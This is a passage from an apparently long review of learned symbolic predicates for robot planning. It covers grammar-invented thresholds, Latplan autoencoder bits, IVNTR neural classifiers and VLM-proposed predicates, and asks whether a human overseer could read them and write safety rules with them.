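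| Environment | Solved with invented predicates | Solved with hand-written predicates | Solved with goal predicates only | Average number of predicates | Goal predicates among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickPlace1D | 98.6% | 98.4% | 39.6% | 5.9 | 1 |
| Blocks | 98.4% | 98.6% | 3.2% | 6.0 | 2 |
| Painting | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 22.1 | 4 |
| Tools | 96.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 27.4 | 6 |

The invented predicates are about as good for planning as the hand-written ones, and without them the robot cannot solve most tasks. But learning takes much longer when the program has to invent the predicates. For Blocks, it takes nearly three hours, compared with less than two minutes when people supply them.

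An overseer would have to understand about 18 invented predicates in Painting and 21 in Tools. The number in Tools varied between runs (standard deviation 4.4), so retraining on the same kind of task can produce a noticeably different vocabulary.

The program also could not have invented the human concept of a screwdriver fitting a screw, which the Tools environment involves. A screwdriver only works if its shape is similar enough to the screw's, and some screws fit no screwdriver and have to be turned by hand. Testing for fit means comparing a feature of one object with a feature of another, but the grammar can only compare a single feature with a constant. The robot compensates by trying up to 1,000 abstract plans until one works. When Silver and colleagues limited it to the first abstract plan, its success rate fell from 96.8% to 42.8%.

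The same limitation would prevent the program from inventing WithinReach(person, robot), which depends on the distance between two positions. However useful this predicate might be, the program could use it only if people supplied either the predicate itself or distance as a feature.

### Predicates that resist a plain reading

For each environment, Silver and colleagues list the predicates and operators from one successful run. Many are easy to understand. In Tools, for example, P2 means that a screwdriver's size is at most 0.503. The robot cannot pick up tools that are too large, so "small enough to pick up" seems a fair name for P2.

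In Painting, P4 is true of a widget if its y coordinate is at most −0.306. Under the robot's operators, it can wash, dry, paint or pick up a widget only if P4 is true, and putting the widget in the box or on the shelf makes P4 false. So P4 seems to stand for "not put away yet", but only because the box and shelf are both at y coordinates above −0.306. If somebody moved the shelf below that value, P4 would stay true of widgets put on it.

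P9 is harder to name. Its definition is "for all widgets, not (grasp ≤ 0.25)", where grasp is the rotation of the gripper when it took hold of the widget. The robot needs to hold a widget from the side to put it on the shelf and from above to put it in the box. Judging by the operators, a low value means a grasp from the side, so P9 is true when the robot is holding nothing or holding a widget from above. No ordinary word covers both cases. An overseer who saw P9 among the preconditions for picking up a widget might call it HandEmpty, which would be wrong whenever the robot was holding a widget from above.

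A stranger example from the Tools vocabulary is P15, which literally means "not every nail is on every contraption". In effect, it means "this task involves nails", though it sounds like a statement about unfinished work. Each nail goes on only one contraption, and there are always at least two contraptions, so P15 is true from start to finish in any task with nails. If there are no nails, "every nail is on every contraption" is true by default, so P15 is false.

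The learned operator requires P15 to be true before the robot can pick up a hammer. In the simulation, the robot can pick up a hammer even when there are no nails. Like the PickPlace1D precondition in the first section, this precondition only rules out a pointless move.

Some preconditions come from coincidences in the demonstrations. The program learns an operator's preconditions by taking the atoms about the relevant objects that were true every time the action occurred. In Painting, the operator for opening the box's lid requires P7, which means that no widget is in any box. The robot had always opened the lid to put the first widget in, so the box had always been empty. An overseer might conclude that the robot could never open a box with something inside, and so leave that case out of a safety rule.

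### A different planner, a different vocabulary

For PickPlace1D, the researchers' own predicates were Covers, Held and HandEmpty. The program invented equivalents of Held and HandEmpty, plus two predicates that the researchers had not thought to include. One is the "not on any target" predicate from the first section. The other, "no block is on this target", stops the planner from placing a block on a target that another block will need. With both, planning took 0.006 seconds on average instead of 0.045. People can easily understand these two predicates.

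The predicates a robot invents also depend on how the search scores them. A common alternative to scoring by planning time is bisimulation, which requires abstract states to predict one another correctly. *Discovering State and Action Abstractions for Generalized Task and Motion Planning* (Curtis, Silver and colleagues, 2021) sets three conditions for bisimulation: every abstract action must correspond to a real action with the same effect, some abstract action must be available whenever a real one is, and the features must distinguish goal states from all others.

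Silver and colleagues tried a version of this that minimises the number of wrong predictions on the demonstrations. In Blocks, On, OnTable and Holding were enough to meet that objective, so the program did not add NothingAbove or HandEmpty, and it solved only 19% of the tasks. They found that the method consistently chose good predicates but too few of them. Even with the same robot and blocks, whether an overseer has a suitable predicate for a rule about an empty hand depends on which score the program uses.

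Even with the score fixed, the invented predicates can depend on details of the planner. The outer search relies on a heuristic, which estimates how many actions remain before the goal. Silver and colleagues normally used the LMCut heuristic, but they repeated the Blocks experiment with hAdd. The program again invented Holding, NothingAbove and HandEmpty, but its fourth predicate was NotOnAnyBlock instead of NotHolding.

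The paper compares the robot's invented predicates with those that planning researchers have long used for block stacking. The standard predicate Clear means that nothing is on a block and the robot isn't holding it. The invented vocabulary replaces Clear with NothingAbove and NotOnAnyBlock. With the hAdd heuristic, the outer search needed an average of 121.6 nodes using the invented predicates and 3,883 using the standard ones. With the LMCut heuristic, there was almost no difference (2,949 and 2,941, respectively).

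In a separate test, Silver and colleagues gave an established planner a problem with 36 blocks. The planner found a plan in 12.5 seconds with the invented predicates, but failed to find one in two hours with the standard ones.

The explanation lies mostly in the search, which explores states in order of the actions taken so far plus the estimated number remaining. In a small problem with the standard predicates, hAdd estimates 9 remaining actions at the start, when there are actually 10. After the robot correctly picks up a block, the estimate jumps to 13, although only 9 actions remain. The correct move looks like a mistake, so the search wastes time on alternatives. With the invented predicates, the estimates are 14 before the move and 16 after it. Both are too high, but the estimate was never too low in the problems Silver and colleagues examined, which was enough to avoid most of the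 wasted effort.

They stress that hAdd is an unusual choice for this kind of search and that nobody should expect such large gains in general. But the experiment shows that an overseer can understand a predicate without knowing why the program invented it. NotOnAnyBlock is clear enough for an overseer to use straight away, yet the program invented it to compensate for a flaw in a heuristic. An engineer who replaced the heuristic might remove the predicate from the vocabulary without knowing that a safety rule depended on it.

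Clear and NothingAbove are also easy to mix up. When a block is in the gripper, NothingAbove is true of it but Clear is false, so anyone who read NothingAbove as "ready to have another block put on it" would be wrong about that block.

### Discarding the human concept as a duplicate

Before the hill climb starts, the program discards any candidate predicate that looks redundant because it has the same truth values as an earlier one for all objects in every training state. Since the program lists candidates from simplest to most complex, it keeps the simplest of those that match. Silver and colleagues took this rule from Curtis and colleagues, who drop a feature if a simpler one has the same value on every transition they collected.

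Curtis and colleagues also remove logically equivalent formulas. This is harmless because such formulas agree in every possible state. Formulas that agree on the training data may still differ in other states, so keeping only one of them may leave the wrong concept.

Suppose a kitchen robot learns to handle pans on a counter 2 metres long, with a stove on the right half and a cooling rack on the left. In the training data, pan temperatures range from 20 to 120 °C. Every pan on the left is below 40 °C, and every pan on the right is above 50 °C, some only slightly. A person would want a predicate for "cool enough to touch", and "temperature ≤ 45 °C" would work. This predicate has a penalty of 1 because 45 °C is a quarter of the way through the range. The midpoint, 70 °C, would have no penalty but would wrongly include some of the warm pans on the right.

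"Position ≤ 1 metre" also incurs no penalty, because 1 metre is the midpoint of the counter. In every training state, it is true of exactly the same pans as "temperature ≤ 45 °C", so the program keeps the position test and discards the temperature test. The planner will then use a pan's position to determine whether the robot can hand it to somebody. If a cook takes a hot pan out of the oven and puts it straight on the rack, the planner will wrongly treat it as safe to hand over.

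A better scoring function would not help, because the temperature test is removed before scoring begins. More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help either, and nearly optimal ones may make the problem worse, since an efficient demonstrator has no reason to put a hot pan on the rack and take it back again. A single training state with a hot pan on the left would be enough to keep both predicates, although the hill climb could still select the position test if it made planning faster.

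Something like this may have happened with Holding in Blocks. The robot's data included a feature for whether the gripper had grasped a block, so the grammar could express Holding directly. If carried blocks were always higher than all the others during training, the grasp test and the height test would have been duplicates. They would also have had the same penalty if 0.875 was the midpoint of the recorded heights, and the program would have kept whichever it listed first. Silver and colleagues don't say why the program chose height, so this is a guess. If it is right, the order in which somebody listed a block's features determined whether the program defined Holding by grasp or by height.

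## What happens when the predicates are neural networks?

The planning robots in the previous section could only invent predicates, such as a threshold on a block's height, that fit a small grammar. The grammar ruled out many useful concepts, but an engineer could read the definition of Holding and see that it was a height test. A neural network can compute a true-or-false value from a photograph or a cloud of 3D points, which the grammar could not handle. But the predicate's only definition is then a long list of numerical weights, so people have to infer its meaning from when it is true and how the planner uses it.

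### Latplan: symbols from pictures

An early example is Latplan, which Masataro Asai and Alex Fukunaga introduced in 2018. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021) describes a later, more complete version. This version is trained on pairs of images from before and after a move, for instance in a sliding-tile puzzle made from a photograph. Nobody tells the program which move it was, or even that the picture consists of tiles.

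Latplan's main component is an autoencoder, the kind of neural network that inspired auto-encoding logic programs. Its encoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder is trained to rebuild the image from that code. The code is a list of bits, each true or false, so a planner can treat it as an abstract state. Other networks sort the image pairs into actions and learn each action's preconditions and effects. A user then supplies pictures of the starting position and the goal. Latplan encodes both, an ordinary planner finds a route between the two codes, and the decoder turns each step back into a picture.

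For a puzzle with 15 tiles, Latplan produced a vocabulary of 200 bits, z0 to z199, and found the shortest solution to a 14-move problem. One of its operators, a1, requires z36 to be true and z16 to be false, among other things, and makes z60 true and z87 false. These bits are predicates of arity 0, meaning they take no arguments, because each describes the whole picture rather than a particular tile. Nobody could use them to write a rule about every tile, and Latplan needs retraining whenever new objects appear.

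Asai and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot interpret the codes, and they offer the decoded pictures as a remedy. An overseer can check a plan by looking at the pictures, but the pictures don't provide symbols for writing rules.

Latplan was never meant to match human concepts. It is for situations where no person is available to write a vocabulary, such as autonomous space exploration. Asai and colleagues also cite the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, who call a system "parasitic" if it only learns to recognise symbols that people gave it, since those symbols already divide up the world in a human way.

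### Bits that flip on the same picture

The early version of Latplan produced unstable bits, which was a more immediate problem than opacity. Asai and Kajino (2019), in *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder*, found that some bits changed when the encoder processed the same image twice, or a copy with a little noise added. They named this the symbol stability problem. The usual measure of an autoencoder's quality doesn't capture it, because the rebuilt images can be almost perfect while the bits are flipping.

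The encoder computes a probability for each bit and then draws the bit at random. If the probability is close to 50%, the bit is practically a coin flip. The decoder can still rebuild the image if it has learned to ignore that bit, and Latplan usually has more bits than it needs. A puzzle with eight tiles and one gap has 9! = 362,880 arrangements, which 19 bits can encode, but a user who doesn't know this might allow 100.

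A planner cannot ignore the spare bits in the same way. If one scene has several codes, the planner treats them as different states and may search the same situation repeatedly. It may also fail to find any plan, because no sequence of actions leads to the code for the goal picture. An overseer would have a similar problem, since a rule that uses an unstable bit could give different verdicts on the same photograph.

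Asai and Kajino also discovered that Latplan had worked as well as it did partly by accident. The standard training method for this kind of autoencoder adds a term, KL, that measures how far the bits' probabilities are from 50%. Minimising

reconstruction error + KL

therefore pulls every bit towards a coin flip unless the image requires otherwise. Latplan's code had a minus sign in front of KL, so training pushed the probabilities away from 50% and made the bits more stable.

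Their own solution has two parts. After training, the encoder stops drawing bits at random and takes the more probable value, so an identical image always gets an identical code. This doesn't help if noise pushes a probability from 49% to 51%, so they also added a penalty during training:

new loss = old loss + α × (number of true bits)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, a bit that the decoder does not need stays false. Asai and Kajino compare this to the closed-world assumption.

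To measure stability, they encoded 100 images 100 times each, with fresh noise each time. A bit that is true with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0 for a perfectly stable bit and 0.25 for a coin flip. On a tile puzzle with handwritten digits and 100 bits, the average variance was 0.084 with the standard training method, 0.0086 with the accidental minus sign and 0.0000037 with the new penalty. About one bit per image had an unusual value with the minus sign, compared with about one bit in every 2,700 images with the new penalty. The reconstruction error was below 0.0001 in both cases.

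Planning improved too. On 100 problems with very noisy images, the version of Latplan that learns its own actions solved 24 with the old encoder and 62 with the new one. Without noise, it solved 70 and 89. But the penalty needs spare bits. When the user allowed only 36, the penalty made the rebuilt images noticeably worse in most of the puzzles.

The 2021 version of Latplan still treats symbol stability as a basic requirement, meaning that similar images of the same situation should have the same code. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) suggests what happens without it. The paper tests a program that learns operators from states in which some atoms have the wrong truth value. An average of one wrong value per action prevented the program from learning the exact operators in five domains, including one with blocks, although it succeeded with an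 average of two in two other domains. In several domains the failures probably came from missing preconditions. If noise makes a precondition look false in a few percent of cases, the program leaves it out of the operator. The planner will then consider actions that it should have ruled out, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake for an overseer.

Even a perfectly stable bit can fail to match a human concept. Asai and Kajino also used a puzzle called Lights Out, in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. A person would describe a 4 × 4 grid with 16 predicates, one for each light. When Asai and Kajino allowed the new encoder 100 bits, it used 16, the smallest number that can distinguish all 65,536 states.

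The loss doesn't require each bit to stand for one light. Bit 1 could mean "light 1 is on" and bit 2 could mean "exactly one of lights 1 and 2 is on", and the decoder could still work out both lights. The penalty on true bits doesn't favor one bit per light either. Any code that gives each of the 65,536 states its own list of 16 bits uses every possible list once, so the average number of true bits is 8 if all states are equally common. One bit per light may well be the easiest code for a network to learn, but that would be due to the network and the images rather than the training objective.

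### Effect vectors

An autoencoder has to preserve everything that affects the picture, even what doesn't matter for planning. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (Li, Silver and colleagues, 2025) instead trains networks on what actions change. Its system, IVNTR, extends the bilevel planning method from the previous section, keeping the score based on planning time but replacing the grammar with neural classifiers. The score can't train a network directly because it doesn't indicate how to adjust the weights, so IVNTR first trains many candidate networks on these changes, then uses the score to choose among them.

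IVNTR begins by guessing how each action affects a predicate that doesn't exist yet. This guess is called an effect vector, and it has one entry for each action:

- +1 means that the action switches the predicate on, so it should be false before the action and true afterwards.
- −1 means that the action switches it off, so it should be true before and false afterwards.
- 0 means that the predicate should have the same value before and after.

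The vector and the demonstrations are enough to train a network, so no person has to label any states. If the network can fit the vector, IVNTR has found a possible predicate; otherwise, the guess was probably wrong.

Li and colleagues illustrate a wrong guess with a robot that has a camera in its hand. The robot looks at an object (Gaze), then takes hold of it (Grasp). If the vector is [+1, +1, 0, 0], where the first two entries are for Gaze and Grasp, the predicate has to be true after Gaze and false before Grasp. But Grasp immediately follows Gaze, so the state after Gaze is also the state before Grasp, and the network would have to output both true and false for it.

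The contradiction shows up in the training loss. If the network gives this state a probability p of being true, the two labels together add −ln p − ln(1 − p) to the loss. Training cannot reduce this sum below about 1.39, its value at p = 0.5. With the vector [+1, −1, 0, 0], the state between the two actions needs only the label "true", so the contradiction disappears.

A human predicate such as "the hand camera sees the object" would fit this second vector. In Li and colleagues' example of a hand-written operator, Grasp does switch off a predicate called HandSees. But "the hand is in the position it takes for looking" might fit just as well. If somebody removed the object while the robot was looking at it, the first predicate would become false while the second stayed true. An effect vector specifies when a predicate changes, but not which of the things that change at that moment the network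 will detect.

IVNTR can also invent the negation of a predicate just as easily as the predicate itself, because if a network fits a vector, the opposite network fits the vector with all its signs reversed. In a domain where satellites point instruments at targets, IVNTR invented a predicate P3_0 that seems to mean "this satellite is *not* in position for this target". The operators mostly use "not P3_0", so an overseer who overlooked the double negative would get the rule backwards.

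### Searching for vectors that work

A domain with 10 actions has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible effect vectors, and IVNTR has to search separately for each combination of object types. Training a network for every vector would take far too long, so Li and colleagues arrange the vectors in a tree. The root is the vector with only zeros, and each step down the tree changes one zero to +1 or −1. This arrangement suits predicates that only a few actions affect.

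After training a network, IVNTR calculates its loss for each action on demonstrations that weren't used in training. If the loss is high for an action whose entry is 0, the predicate's value probably changes during that action, so the search prioritizes vectors with +1 or −1 in that place. If the loss is high for an entry that is already +1 or −1, the search drops other vectors that share the entry. Li and colleagues concede that this could occasionally remove a good vector. In a domain where the robot engraves blocks so that they fit together, the method needed at most half as many attempts as searches that ignored the losses.

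IVNTR puts every network with a low enough loss into a pool, then uses hill climbing to pick the set of predicates with the best planning score. It may also combine the networks with "not" and "for all".

People still supply the types of objects, the goal predicates, the predicates that never change during a task, and the actions. Of these, the actions probably influence the invented predicates most. Gaze, Grasp and Drop divide the robot's behaviour at points that make sense to people, and the invented predicates have to change at those points. This gives some reason to expect them to match human concepts better than Latplan's do, since Latplan also has to discover the actions.

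### Are the machine's predicates better than ours?

Li and colleagues tested IVNTR in six simulated domains. The test tasks were harder than the demonstrations, with more objects and usually longer plans. IVNTR solved 77% of them on average. The grammar from the previous section solved none of them in the five domains where Li and colleagues could use it. An autoencoder loosely based on Latplan solved 34.8% of the harder tasks in the satellite domain, but at most 1.2% in any other domain.

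For comparison, they also skipped the search in two domains and trained the networks on effect vectors from the predicates that people had designed. In Blocks, the robot has to pack blocks into pairs. In Climb-Measure, it has to take people's temperatures, and may first have to move platforms and climb onto them.

| Tasks | Networks trained on human effect vectors | IVNTR | Planner built by experts |
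|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, similar to the demonstrations | 80.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Blocks, harder | 62.8% | 82.0% | 100.0% |
| Climb-Measure, similar to the demonstrations | 90.4% | 91.6% | 90.0% |
| Climb-Measure, harder | 61.2% | 65.6% | 81.6% |

Li and colleagues see this as a strength of their method, because it can find better abstractions than the ones people engineered. The planning scores support them in Blocks, where IVNTR's score was less than half that of the human vectors (lower is better), but the difference in Climb-Measure is small. In Blocks, at least, someone who only wanted the robot to finish its tasks would have no reason to insist on human vectors.

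The last column complicates this conclusion, because the expert-built planner, which uses the human predicates with classifiers that people designed, did better than IVNTR on the harder tasks in both domains. So the human predicates work well for planning in Blocks, but giving a network only their effect vectors and leaving it to find the rest worked less well.

A plausible explanation is that some human concepts are hard to learn from before-and-after pairs. The search keeps only vectors that a network has managed to fit, whereas a network may fail to fit the human vectors. If this explanation is right, departing from human concepts helps when networks are trained this way, and better training might reduce that advantage. The comparison also covers only two domains, and some of the expert-built planner's lead may come from other parts that people designed.

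Li and colleagues also tested IVNTR on a real four-legged robot with an arm, using predicates learned in simulation. They ran 18 tasks in each of two domains, with up to three attempts per task. In Climb-Measure, IVNTR's average success rate was 77.8%, compared with 83.3% for an expert-built planner. In Climb-Transport, where the robot fetches an object and drops it into a container, IVNTR averaged 54.6% and the expert-built planner 59.2%. These differences are too small to mean much with so few tasks. Most failures came from errors in perception and in locating the robot. The most common failure in Climb-Transport was that the robot dropped the object just outside the container.

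### What do P1_1 and P2_1 mean?

For Climb-Transport, Li and colleagues published part of the learned vocabulary. P1_1 takes only the robot as an argument, while P2_1 and P2_2 take the robot and a target, which can be the object or the container. The operators use them as follows:

| Action | P1_1 | P2_1 | P2_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a platform | must be true | | |
| Move to where the platform should go | must be true | | |
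| Move away from a platform, on the ground | must be true | | |
| Move to a place for looking at the target | | switches on | |
| Walk onto a platform | | switches on | |
| Gaze at the target | | must be true | switches on |
| Grasp the object | must be true, switches off | must be true | must be true |
| Move away from on top of a platform | | must be true | must be true |
| Drop the object into the container | | must be true | must be true |

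Li and colleagues explain these predicates by the order they impose. Picking up a platform requires P1_1 to be true, and grasping the object makes it false, so the robot has to finish moving platforms before it takes the object. The constraint makes sense because the robot can't move a platform with its hand full.

"Has not grasped the object yet" describes P1_1 correctly throughout the table. An overseer would probably guess HandEmpty instead, because P1_1 is true before the robot grasps the object and false afterwards. But unlike HandEmpty, P1_1 stays true while the robot is carrying a platform. "Not holding the object" is a better guess, but P1_1 stays false after the robot drops the object.

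This still doesn't show what the network detects. P1_1 depends only on the robot's own features, such as the positions of its base and hand and how far the gripper is open. None of these directly records whether the robot has ever grasped something. The network might have learned to detect that the gripper has closed to a certain width around the object, or that the hand is in a particular position after a grasp. Either cue could produce the right order of actions in the demonstrations, but with a thinner object or a different way of carrying it, one might fail while the other still worked.

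P2_1 seems to mean that the robot is in the right place to deal with the target. It becomes true when the robot moves to a place for looking or walks onto a platform, and it must be true before the robot can gaze, grasp or drop. Oddly, nothing in the table makes it false, even when the robot moves away, perhaps because the robot is by then carrying the object and the two are still close together. Physically, P2_1 could mean that the target is within a certain distance, that the arm can reach it, or that it is at a suitable height. The difference hardly matters for planning this task, but it matters a great deal for a rule such as "never drop anything unless the container is within reach".

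The networks track something about the physical world. In the inner search, the planner uses them to check each movement. Without these checks, the success rate on the harder tasks fell from 93.2% to 16.8% with satellites, and from 88.4% to 1.4% in a simpler version of Climb-Measure. A predicate called P3 has to be true before the robot can pick up a platform, and it was correctly false for most, but not all, of the unsuitable places to stand. "Standing where it can reach the platform" would be a reasonable name for it.

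Some of the vocabularies are much easier to read. In the satellite domain, Calibrate switches on P1_0, which every instrument needs before it can take a reading, so "calibrated" is an obvious name. Spraying a target with one of two chemicals switches on P2_0, which the camera requires, and spraying it with the other switches on P2_1, which the infrared sensor requires. Each of these predicates records whether a particular action has happened, and people already have a word for that action. Li and colleagues print the full operators only for this domain and describe those in the other domains as more sophisticated, so it may not be typical.

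Borys and Stepanova (2026) write in *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* that the IVNTR researchers explicitly call the physical meaning of their predicates hard to interpret. The IVNTR paper and its appendices contain no such statement, and the section on interpretation covers only how the predicates order the actions. Still, P1_1 suggests that the description is fair.

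Borys and Stepanova propose using neural networks, if at all, only for simple facts such as a block's material, and building complicated concepts from these facts with readable rules. Their program learned what counts as a correctly built tower in a simulated block world, and its rules are easy to follow. But people chose which predicates it should learn, so it did not have to invent any. Borys and Stepanova also found that slightly wrong rules were sometimes good enough to complete the task, so an overseer would still have to check the rules.

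### People who are not part of the action

Li and colleagues warn that neural predicates become less reliable when the planner combines them with "for all", because the classifier must then be right about every object. If a classifier is right about each object 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right about all of 3 objects 94% of the time, but about all of 50 objects only 36% of the time. Real errors are rarely independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. The same problem makes "No person is within reach" harder to evaluate as the room fills up.

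IVNTR also assumes that an action can only change predicates about the objects it involves, so moving the robot towards block b1 can only change predicates about the robot and b1. Li and colleagues note that this holds in many planning domains but not all, and that without it IVNTR would have great difficulty working out which predicates an action had changed. Wang and colleagues, whose follow-up system uses a language model, add that IVNTR is slow to learn in complex domains.

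The assumption causes a problem for WithinReach(person, robot), the predicate in the safety rule from the first section. Suppose the robot comes within reach of a bystander as it moves towards b1, so WithinReach changes from false to true. The bystander is not one of the objects in the action, so under the assumption the value should stay the same, and IVNTR counts the change as an error. A network that was better at detecting people within reach would therefore have a higher loss in such cases. If they were common in the demonstrations, the search could discard the predicate that the overseer needed.

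## Do predicates proposed by language models mean what their names say?

The neural predicates in the previous section have labels like P1_1, and people have to work out afterwards what the networks detect. Since 2024, several research groups have reversed this order. A language model first proposes predicates with names in ordinary English that an overseer can read, such as Cooked(patty) or NoObjectsOnTop(table), and the rest of the system decides which to keep.

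A classifier still determines when a predicate is true, whatever the predicate is called. *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, as the classifier. Its system, pix2pred, gives the VLM a picture and queries whether Cooked(patty1) is true. In *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a VLM writes a short Python program for each predicate, and the program may in turn query a VLM about part of an image. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also uses Python programs, but these read only recorded features of objects, such as colour. UniPred, the system of Wang and colleagues, trains a neural network for each predicate, using labels derived from a language model's prediction of which actions change that predicate. In all four systems, the classifier can fail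 to match what the name means, but for different reasons.

### How pix2pred gets its predicates

pix2pred learns from 3 to 12 demonstrations per domain. For each one, the VLM receives the images from before and after every action, the names of the actions and a short description of each object. The prompt asks for every atom that might matter, along with synonyms and antonyms. A program then replaces the particular objects with variables, so that a statement about an apple on a coffee table becomes a predicate about any movable object and any table. In most domains this produces more than 100 distinct predicates.

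The VLM next labels each atom in each state as true, false or unknown, and pix2pred counts "unknown" as false. In one example from Athalye and colleagues, a robot in a simulated burger kitchen has just picked up a bun, and the VLM answers "unknown" for available(robot), busy(robot) and free(robot), so the abstract state describes the robot as neither busy nor free. This hardly matters in a burger kitchen, but if a system treated WithinReach(person, robot) the same way, it would record the person as out of reach whenever the image was too blurred to judge.

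After the first state, the VLM's prompt contains the previous image, the previous labels and the action just taken, along with the current image. The VLM has to give the expected changes before the visible ones. Athalye and colleagues found this kind of step-by-step reasoning essential for accurate labels, but it also means that a label can come from the name of an action. After an action called Cook, "cooked" is the expected label, and if the grill had been off, the evidence in the image would have to outweigh that expectation.

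During training, a follow-up prompt makes the VLM check its labels. The robot skips this check in use, so the same predicate name refers to a slightly different classifier than it did in training.

### Choosing between NextTo and Touching

pix2pred picks a small vocabulary from this pool with Silver and colleagues' hill climb, which scores predicates by estimated planning time. According to Athalye and colleagues, the search automatically chooses among near-synonyms such as NextTo and Touching, and finds the ones that are useful for planning and that the VLM labels most accurately. For a piece of lettuce in the burger kitchen, for example, the VLM proposed chopped, cut, sliced, whole, uncut and several others. The labels for chopped and cut were both accurate, and the program kept chopped.

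However, the search has no correct labels to check against. It can only detect whether the labels fit a small set of operators that reproduces the demonstrations. Suppose the VLM's answers for NextTo vary between nearly identical images, while it labels every cup within 10 cm of a juicer as Touching it. The search would drop NextTo because its labels lead to many different operators, many of which reflect labelling errors. It would keep Touching, even though the label is wrong for a cup 5 cm away, because the error is consistent. So the search is good at removing brittle predicates, but it can keep a predicate whose meaning is consistently wrong.

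Athalye and colleagues also tried letting the VLM choose the vocabulary itself. For the burger tasks, it picked useful predicates such as Cooked and Chopped, but also Raw, Available and Whole, which were redundant or had inconsistent labels. The robot then learned too many operators and did worse on new tasks. Without any selection, it failed completely. Having both Raw and Cooked would also be awkward for an overseer, because the VLM labels each one separately and a patty could be labeled both or neither. A rule about raw meat might then give different results depending on which word the overseer used.

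### Fifteen out of fifteen, and ten out of fifteen

Athalye and colleagues tested pix2pred on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. In Cleanup, the robot clears and wipes a table, and in Juice, it operates a juicer. People recorded 6 demonstrations for Cleanup and 10 for Juice by doing the tasks themselves and taking photos from their own point of view. Each domain had five new tasks with three starting situations each, and a trial counted as a success if the system produced a correct plan. pix2pred succeeded in 15 of 15 trials in Cleanup and 10 of 15 in Juice. A vision-language model that planned directly, with the demonstrations in its prompt, succeeded in 11 and 5.

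The researchers traced all of these failures to the VLM misjudging one or more predicates. The learned operators were correct. Most failures in simulation had the same cause. In these cases the robot had suitable predicates with suitable names, but the truth values were wrong.

Choosing a better name didn't necessarily help. The VLM struggled to recognise whether a cup was under the juicer's waste valve, whether the predicate was called UnderWasteValve, ReadyToReceiveWaste or WithinWasteRegion. Athalye and colleagues then marked and labelled the regions on the table. The resulting predicate, InsideWasteValveRegion, probably depends on those marks. If somebody moved the juicer but not the marks, the predicate might still be true of a cup in the marked region while the waste ran onto the table.

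Sometimes a robot's cameras can't capture what a predicate's name describes. None of Spot's cameras has a reliable view of its hand, so the researchers excluded every proposed visual predicate that mentioned the hand and supplied HandEmpty and Holding themselves.

### Names that mislead

Athalye and colleagues print examples of the learned vocabularies together with the operators. Several predicates have a different role from the one their names suggest:

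| Predicate | Natural reading | Role in the learned operators |
|---|---|---|
| clear5(robot) | Nothing is on top of the robot | The robot's hand is empty |
| CupReceivingLiquid(cup) | Coffee is flowing into the cup | The robot poured into this cup last |
| JugFilled(jug) | There is coffee in the jug | The robot has filled the jug and not yet poured from it |
| NoObjectsOnTop(table) | The table is clear | Becomes true when the robot takes any one object off the table |
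| OutsideJuiceMachine(apple) | The apple is lying somewhere outside the juicer | Also becomes true once the machine has juiced the apple |

The name clear5 is especially confusing because the same operators contain Clear(robot), a predicate that people supplied and that does mean "nothing is on top". Picking up a patty requires both clear5(robot) and Clear(robot) to be true, then makes only clear5(robot) false. An overseer could not reuse a rule about clear5 in two other burger tasks, because the predicate for an empty hand was empty_hands0 in one and "fingers ≤ 0.5" in the other.

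The last two rows show mistakes in the operators. The demonstrators probably had only one object to clear from the table, so removing one object always left it empty. The classifier may well be right about a table with two objects, but the planner will still predict that removing one of them clears the table. In Juice, the operators allow the robot to pick up any movable object that is outside the machine, so they also allow it to juice an apple and then pick the same apple up again.

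Other names are accurate, but the predicates appear in unexpected preconditions. The operator for putting a cup under the waste valve requires IsPlastic(cup), while the one for the juice valve doesn't. The demonstrations contained only successful actions, so the program had no evidence that a glass would work equally well. Running the juicer requires Functional(juicer). The VLM has to judge this from pictures, where a juicer with a faulty motor can look exactly like a working one, so the predicate is a weaker safety check than its name suggests.

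pix2pred can also use threshold predicates from Silver and colleagues' grammar where the simulator provides object features. In a simulated kitchen, the only predicate it invented was "the burner's height is more than 1.59", which becomes true when the robot turns a knob. It seems to stand for "the burner is on", though Athalye and colleagues don't explain why the height should change.

### Python code that an overseer can read

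VisualPredicator learns from its own attempts instead of from demonstrations. Its program for Holding returns false if the gripper is at least half open. Otherwise, it crops the image to the robot and the block and queries a VLM about whether the robot is holding the block. Some predicates are computed entirely from others. OnPlate, for example, is true of a block that is directly on a plate or on top of another block that is on the plate.

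Learning from attempts helps the overseer because the robot records failures as well as successes. Early in learning, a set of predicates scores well if the resulting preconditions allow a skill where it worked and rule it out where it failed. A requirement like IsPlastic would be less likely to be kept if the robot had ever used a glass.

In four of five simulated domains, VisualPredicator solved 96% to 100% of the test tasks, about as many as a planner with hand-written predicates. In the fifth, where the robot makes coffee, it solved 65.3%, while the planner with hand-written predicates solved 99.3%. Liang and colleagues name the VLM's reliability as a primary limitation of the system, and this seems to have affected the operators learned for making coffee. In three of the four operators for pouring, the robot is no longer holding the jug afterwards. In one of the two for switching on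 the coffee machine, the jug is no longer in the machine afterwards. Neither skill should have that effect, so the VLM probably misjudged the images.

It also failed to recognise reliably whether the jug was full, and the researchers had to supply that predicate themselves.

The code makes some mismatches easy to find. In block stacking, the system invented EmptyGripper. Its description refers to the gripper being empty in the image, but the code never looks at the image. It only tests whether the fingers are fully open, so a gripper that has closed on nothing does not count as empty. An engineer can discover this by reading a few lines, which is impossible with P1_1. (Where the code passes a question to a VLM, of course, reading it reveals only the question.)

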